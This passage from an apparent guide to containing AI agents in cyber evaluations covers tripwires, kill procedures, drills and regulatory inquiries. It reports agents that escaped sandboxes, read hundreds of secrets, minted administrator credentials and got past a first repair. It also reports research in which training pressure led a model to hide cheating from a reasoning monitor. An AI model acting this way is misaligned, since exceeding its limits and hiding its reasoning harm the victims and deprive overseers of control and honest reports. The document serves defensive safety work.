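The total also resets to zero with each new run. If five attempts at the same task each probe the network a little, the total for every run may stay below the threshold. The team can therefore keep additional totals for each task and for the whole batch, with a separate allowance for each total. It doesn't need totals or allowances for events that never happen in an honest run.

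### Keeping alarms out of training

An alarm in a test doesn't change the model unless someone trains on the result. But developers use many of the same tripwires during reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns to repeat whatever earned a high score. If an alarm ends a training task with no score, it acts as a penalty even if nobody intended one. The model can avoid the penalty by behaving well or by misbehaving in a way that the tripwire misses, and training rewards both equally.

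Anthropic modified its real-time classifier before using it in training environments, to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Discarding flagged attempts would probably not remove that incentive, because cheating that the classifier missed would still be rewarded.

Google measured what can happen when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning, in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

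Over the course of training, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheats that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training signal no longer covered the reasoning, the model wrote about cheating at a roughly constant rate.

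Even a perfect monitor that depended on the reasoning could have caught at most 89% of the cheats at the start and 64% at the end. It might also have raised fewer alarms as the cheating grew, which would have looked like progress. This evidence comes from a single small run, but the comparison run makes it fairly convincing that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

Developers can also expose a model's reasoning to the training signal by accident, even in production models. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic did this in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and it was at least the second independent incident of its kind. Anthropic traced the exposure to several configuration errors and has since added technical protections.

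Some writers, such as the blogger thezvi in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, argue that developers should never train on the reasoning they monitor, only on the final result, because they need that reasoning to find out when a model misbehaves. This separation is harder to keep in practice. *Can you just train models not to scheme?* describes a reinforcement-learning stage that scores the model's actions without looking at its reasoning, but an earlier stage of the same training put some pressure on the reasoning.

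If a tripwire shows that a task rewards cheating, developers should repair or remove the task. They can also train good behaviour directly. Anthropic has built environments in which a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model is rewarded only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle. In an experiment, Anthropic took an intermediate version of Mythos 5 and continued training it on more of these and similar environments. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

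Training environments reward and penalise behaviour, so a model could learn to look well behaved only where it expects a check. Developers should keep at least one monitor whose results never influence training. If the alarms used in training go off less often but that monitor finds as much misconduct as before, the model has probably learned to avoid setting off the alarms.

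## Stopping a run and testing that the stop works

A tripwire can end a run, but scripts the agent started, passwords it copied and files it left elsewhere may remain afterwards. The team needs a procedure that deals with all of these and should test it before the batch starts.

### The response in order

Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, set out the US government's general guidance on security incidents, NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3. They distinguish containment, which keeps an incident from spreading, from eradication, which removes what the attacker left behind, and recovery, which returns systems to normal. For an agent test, this might become eight steps:

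1. Block the forbidden action, if it hasn't already happened.
2. Freeze the run, so that the harness stops calling the model and every process in the sandbox halts.
3. Cut the sandbox's network connections and cancel every password and key the agent had or could have found.
4. Check the runs that shared a task, a service or a machine with this one.
5. Copy the records to a place that no agent can reach.
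6. Remove whatever the agent left outside the sandbox.
7. Tell the people and organisations affected.
8. Decide whether to restart, and under what conditions.

Software can do the first three in seconds. People have to do most of the rest, and several of them can work at the same time.

Freezing a run must cover the sandbox as well as the model, because a script in the sandbox keeps running after the harness stops calling the model. Suspending the sandbox instead of deleting it keeps its memory and files for investigators and lets the team resume the run after a false alarm.

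Evaluators may want to let the agent continue to see what it does next. Nelson and colleagues say that organisations sometimes let an attacker continue so they can watch, but warn that the delay can be dangerous because the attacker may gain more access or break into other systems. A test team has less reason to take this risk because it can resume a saved run later with simulated tools and no internet, as Järviniemi and colleagues did with the worst run from UK AISI.

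Cancelling only the passwords in the agent's log may not keep the agent out. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI had a signing key that let them issue themselves new administrator credentials, so deleting their accounts would not have kept them out. Some of the 956 secrets that agents read that day were credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Responders should replace monitoring credentials like these early, and check the tool's reports against another source until they do.

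The team should copy records before it deletes anything. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, which suggested that both companies were dealing with the same attack.

Removing what agents leave behind can be a large job. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of containers that agents had created, disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. If agents leave material on other people's systems, the team should ask the owners to remove it, because logging in with a password the agent stole would be another intrusion, even to clean up.

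Nelson and colleagues recommend fixing the root cause and checking the restored systems before a restart. The team should also test the repair against the same model, since OpenAI's agents got past the first repair within about a day of the restart. After the second break-in, OpenAI began to approve restarts one workload at a time, with conditions on the network, the prompt and the monitoring. Even lower-risk cyber evaluations did not get automatic approval.

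### How much to stop

The team should stop everything that could share the cause of the problem, which may be more than the batch.

| What to stop | When |
| --- | --- |
| One run | The boundary blocked the action, and nothing suggests contact with other runs |
| The batch | The boundary failed, a shared setting or service is at fault, or runs have contacted one another |
| Every run of the model, including training | The model got round a working boundary and could do the same in other tests |
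| Every model in the same environment | Agents may have left keys, accounts or messages that other agents could use |

Stopping only OpenAI's research model, for instance, would not have kept a different model from using the key that earlier agents had left behind.

If the cause is unclear, the team can start with the wider stop and narrow it later. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, after seeing signs of internet access but before identifying the three incidents. According to Out-Law, UK AISI disabled all users' access to the tested models on the day it found its incident.

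Stopping every copof a model requires knowing everywhere it is running. By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family had been shut down. They then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI is building tools that can find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent type or evaluation type. Nelson and colleagues recommend automatically updated inventories of software and services, and a test team could keep a similar list of every running copy of a model.

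### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

When a monitor that reads agents' reasoning flags a concern, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, who may end the experiment. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a system that ends evaluations automatically when nobody answers within "a short period of time", but it hasn't published how long that is.

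With these rules in place on 19 July, the pause could have come one hour after the alert instead of five and a half, even if notification and the decision had each taken the full 30 minutes.

Nelson and colleagues set no time limits. They advise staff to verify that an incident has occurred, estimate its severity, and decide how quickly to respond based on its scope, likely impact and urgency. Under OpenAI's rule, by contrast, the activity stops unless staff can show that the alarm is false.

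That difference makes sense for a test. Most organisations that follow the general guidance have customers who suffer when a service goes down, and Nelson and colleagues note that senior leaders may have to approve shutting down a critical service. An evaluation has no customers, so an engineer on call can safely have that authority. The guidance supports two other parts of OpenAI's plan. It recommends that policies document who may disconnect or shut down systems, and it suggests automating some containment, such as halting an infected container, while also letting staff act manually.

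OpenAI's rule is weak because the agent may continue working while staff investigate. For a severe alert, it would be safer to freeze the run immediately and use the 30 minutes to decide whether it may resume. Anthropic's real-time classifier goes further and ends the task at once. A half-hour investigation before any pause seems more suitable for weak signals that are usually false alarms.

Automatic termination can also fail if it depends on a command reaching the sandbox. A more robust design gives each sandbox permission to run for, say, five minutes at a time, and the monitor keeps renewing it. If the monitor crashes or loses its connection, or an agent disables it, the permission expires and the host machine freezes the run. The drawback is that any monitor fault lasting more than a few minutes halts the whole batch.

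In the example batch, a severe tripwire could freeze all the runs and page the deputy on duty. If nobody answers within five minutes, the system pages the security team. After 15 minutes without an answer, it cancels the batch's credentials, saves the sandboxes and shuts them down.

### What false stops cost

Stopping by default wastes little run time if the stop freezes runs, but much more if it destroys them. Freezing all 100 active runs for an hour uses 100 of the batch's 24,000 run-hours, or about 0.4%, so four such false alarms would use less than 2%. If the system ended 100 runs that were each halfway through their 24 hours, a single false alarm would waste 1,200 run-hours, or 5%.

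Some frozen runs won't resume properly. A network connection may time out, the target may reset, or the agent may notice that the clock has jumped and behave differently. The team can measure how often this happens by freezing and resuming about 20 clean runs in the pilot. The team should repeat any run that a false stop ruins and record the original as censored.

Reviewer fatigue may be a more serious problem. If tripwires wrongly pause 2% of the 1,000 runs, that makes 20 pauses over an 11-day batch. If they are spread evenly around the clock, about seven will happen at night, counting each night as eight hours. Waking someone for each would likely teach staff to dismiss alarms. But a frozen run can wait until morning if its network access and credentials are already cut off. Seven waits of up to eight hours take at most 56 run-hours, about 0.2% of the batch, so the system needs to wake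 someone only when the whole batch stops or there are signs of activity outside the sandbox.

Waiting is harder when a developer wants results in 48 to 72 hours, the usual turnaround at Irregular. If the whole batch stops for eight hours, it loses 11–17% of the available time, and staff may feel pressure to loosen the tripwires or approve a restart without looking closely. A night shift or a reviewer in another time zone is worth paying for on such work. The two people who must approve a restart should also write down why the alarm was false, since having to give a reason makes them less likely to approve without checking.

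### Drills before the batch

Nelson and colleagues recommend exercises to prepare staff and outside partners, and periodic tests to check that written procedures work. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work as intended.

The harness can run a drill without a misbehaving model by replaying a fixed list of tool calls that reliably triggers each limit and does nothing else. The team can temporarily lower the budgets so that each drill takes minutes, then check before launch that the real values are back.

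| Drill | What should happen | Evidence that it worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach every budget and rate cap in turn | The run stops, pauses or slows, as planned | The log names the right limit, and an independent counter agrees |
| Open a path to an outside server that the team owns, and contact it | The run ends and the batch freezes | The outside server's log shows no later contact |
| Use a decoy password | The login fails and the run ends | The alarm names the right run |
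| Start a background script that contacts the run's package server every second, then freeze the run | The script halts too | The package server's log shows no later requests |
| Start a sub-agent that starts another one, then stop the main agent | All three stop | The model provider's log shows no later calls |
| Switch off the monitor | The permission to run expires and the host freezes the sandboxes | No sandbox is active after five minutes |
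| Leave a page unanswered at night | The system pages the security team after five minutes and shuts the batch down after 15 | The paging log and the host's log show the right times |

For each drill, the team should record when the event happened, when the alarm went off and when the last activity took place. The time of the last activity has to come from the network, the host or the model provider, because a dashboard may show "stopped" as soon as someone presses the button, while processes are still running.

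The team should also test stopping 100 runs at once. If each sandbox takes three seconds to stop and the software stops them one at a time, the last run continues for five minutes. Under the example rate cap, it could send 210 more requests in that time. Stopping all the runs in parallel, or cutting the whole batch's network access first, would prevent most of those requests.

Teams should rehearse what happens when nobody answers a page, and they should do it twice. In the first rehearsal, the person on call agrees not to answer, which tests the software. The second is unannounced and also tests whether the phone is on, the rota is right and the person knows what to do. Both should use a batch of scripted runs, so that a failed rehearsal can't harm anything.

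A few successful drills are weak evidence that a stop is reliable. After 20 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 successes in a row, which is practical for automated drills but not for drills that wake people at night. This is another reason to make shutdown automatic when nobody answers.

### Measures for an evaluator or auditor

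An auditor needs figures from both the drills and the real batch. Each of the following can mislead if the team reports it alone.

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to stop | From the first forbidden action to the last activity, with the median and the longest case | Starting the clock at the alarm hides slow detection |
| Share of runs cut short | Runs ended by each limit, tripwire or reviewer, divided by all runs | A low share may mean that the limits are too loose |
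| False stops | Stops that a later review found unnecessary, both per 1,000 runs and as a share of all stops | Reviewers may call a real problem false, so someone else should recheck a sample |
| Alarms left unanswered | Pages without a response by the deadline, divided by all pages | A quick click counts as an answer even if nobody investigated |

The measured time to stop depends most on when the clock starts. In UK AISI's July incident, containment took an hour from discovery but up to three days in total. Reporting only the hour would make the response look excellent, while the total alone would hide how quickly staff acted once they knew. The team should split the total into time to detect, time to decide and time to halt, because different people and systems are responsible for each.

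None of these measures covers incidents that nobody noticed. The auditor can therefore plant scripted violations without telling the operators and count how many they catch. The auditor should also read a random sample of runs that raised no alarm, though this will rarely find anything when violations are as uncommon as they were at Anthropic.

### When an outside firm runs the test

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its pre-release models. It resumed them under a set of practices covering isolation, checks before launch, solvable tasks, a written scope and live monitoring. It has asked every organisation testing those models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices. The monitor must flag any violation of the scope to a person and end the exercise.

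The practices apply in full wherever a partner runs cyber evaluations with its own harness, sandbox or agents. Customers who use Anthropic's models with the normal safeguards don't have to follow them. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally.

The tester can freeze the sandboxes, and the developer can cut off access to the model. Cutting off the model leaves the agent's scripts running, while freezing the sandboxes may leave the same model running in other firms' tests. Both companies should therefore have a way to stop the run and the right to use it without asking the other. Nelson and colleagues recommend that contracts define how the parties share information and who has authority to act, including whether a provider may immediately deactivate a service to contain an incident. The two companies should also rehearse the stop together, since a drill might reveal that each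 expects the other to act.

The contract should specify who reports to whom and how soon. Anthropic identified its three incidents on Friday 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday 27 July. Neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed the intrusion, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings on 30 July. Even a weekend's delay matters to an organisation that doesn't know its credentials have leaked. A tester that works for several developers also needs to hear quickly, because the same mistake could affect its other clients' tests.

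One workable arrangement would be for the tester to tell the developer immediately and preserve the logs, while one company contacts the victims within 24 hours. Choosing that company in advance matters more than which one is chosen. The law may require notifying others too, and Nelson and colleagues point out that these legal duties vary by sector and location and change often. UK AISI briefed the country's National Cyber Security Centre on the day it found its incident, according to Out-Law.

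Reports can also come from outside. Nelson and colleagues recommend a way for third parties to report that an organisation's systems are attacking them. A test team could publish a monitored contact address for the network its sandboxes use, so that a victim can reach someone who can stop the run.

### The European and American inquiries

As of 6 December 2026, the European Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information over the incidents and was assessing their replies, but had not opened formal proceedings, according to a spokesperson's statement quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources expect formal investigations as early as December, though the decision could come in January.

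Officials quoted by Euronext said both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public. The Commission gained the power to enforce the relevant parts of the EU's AI Act on 2 August. Later that month, it took its first regulatory step under the law by asking more than 30 AI companies about safety, security and how they train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In October, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

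A company that ignores such a request, or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, can be fined, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, can demand access to the model and evaluate it. Fines for breaching the Act's obligations can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

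The main legal dispute is whether the Act covers these tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question in October. The Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. Stanciuc reports the counterargument that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption applies, contracts and the companies' own rules will matter more, at least under this law.

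Axios reports that in August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents. A test team that receives such a request should suspend automatic deletion of logs and saved sandboxes, which may otherwise disappear within weeks.
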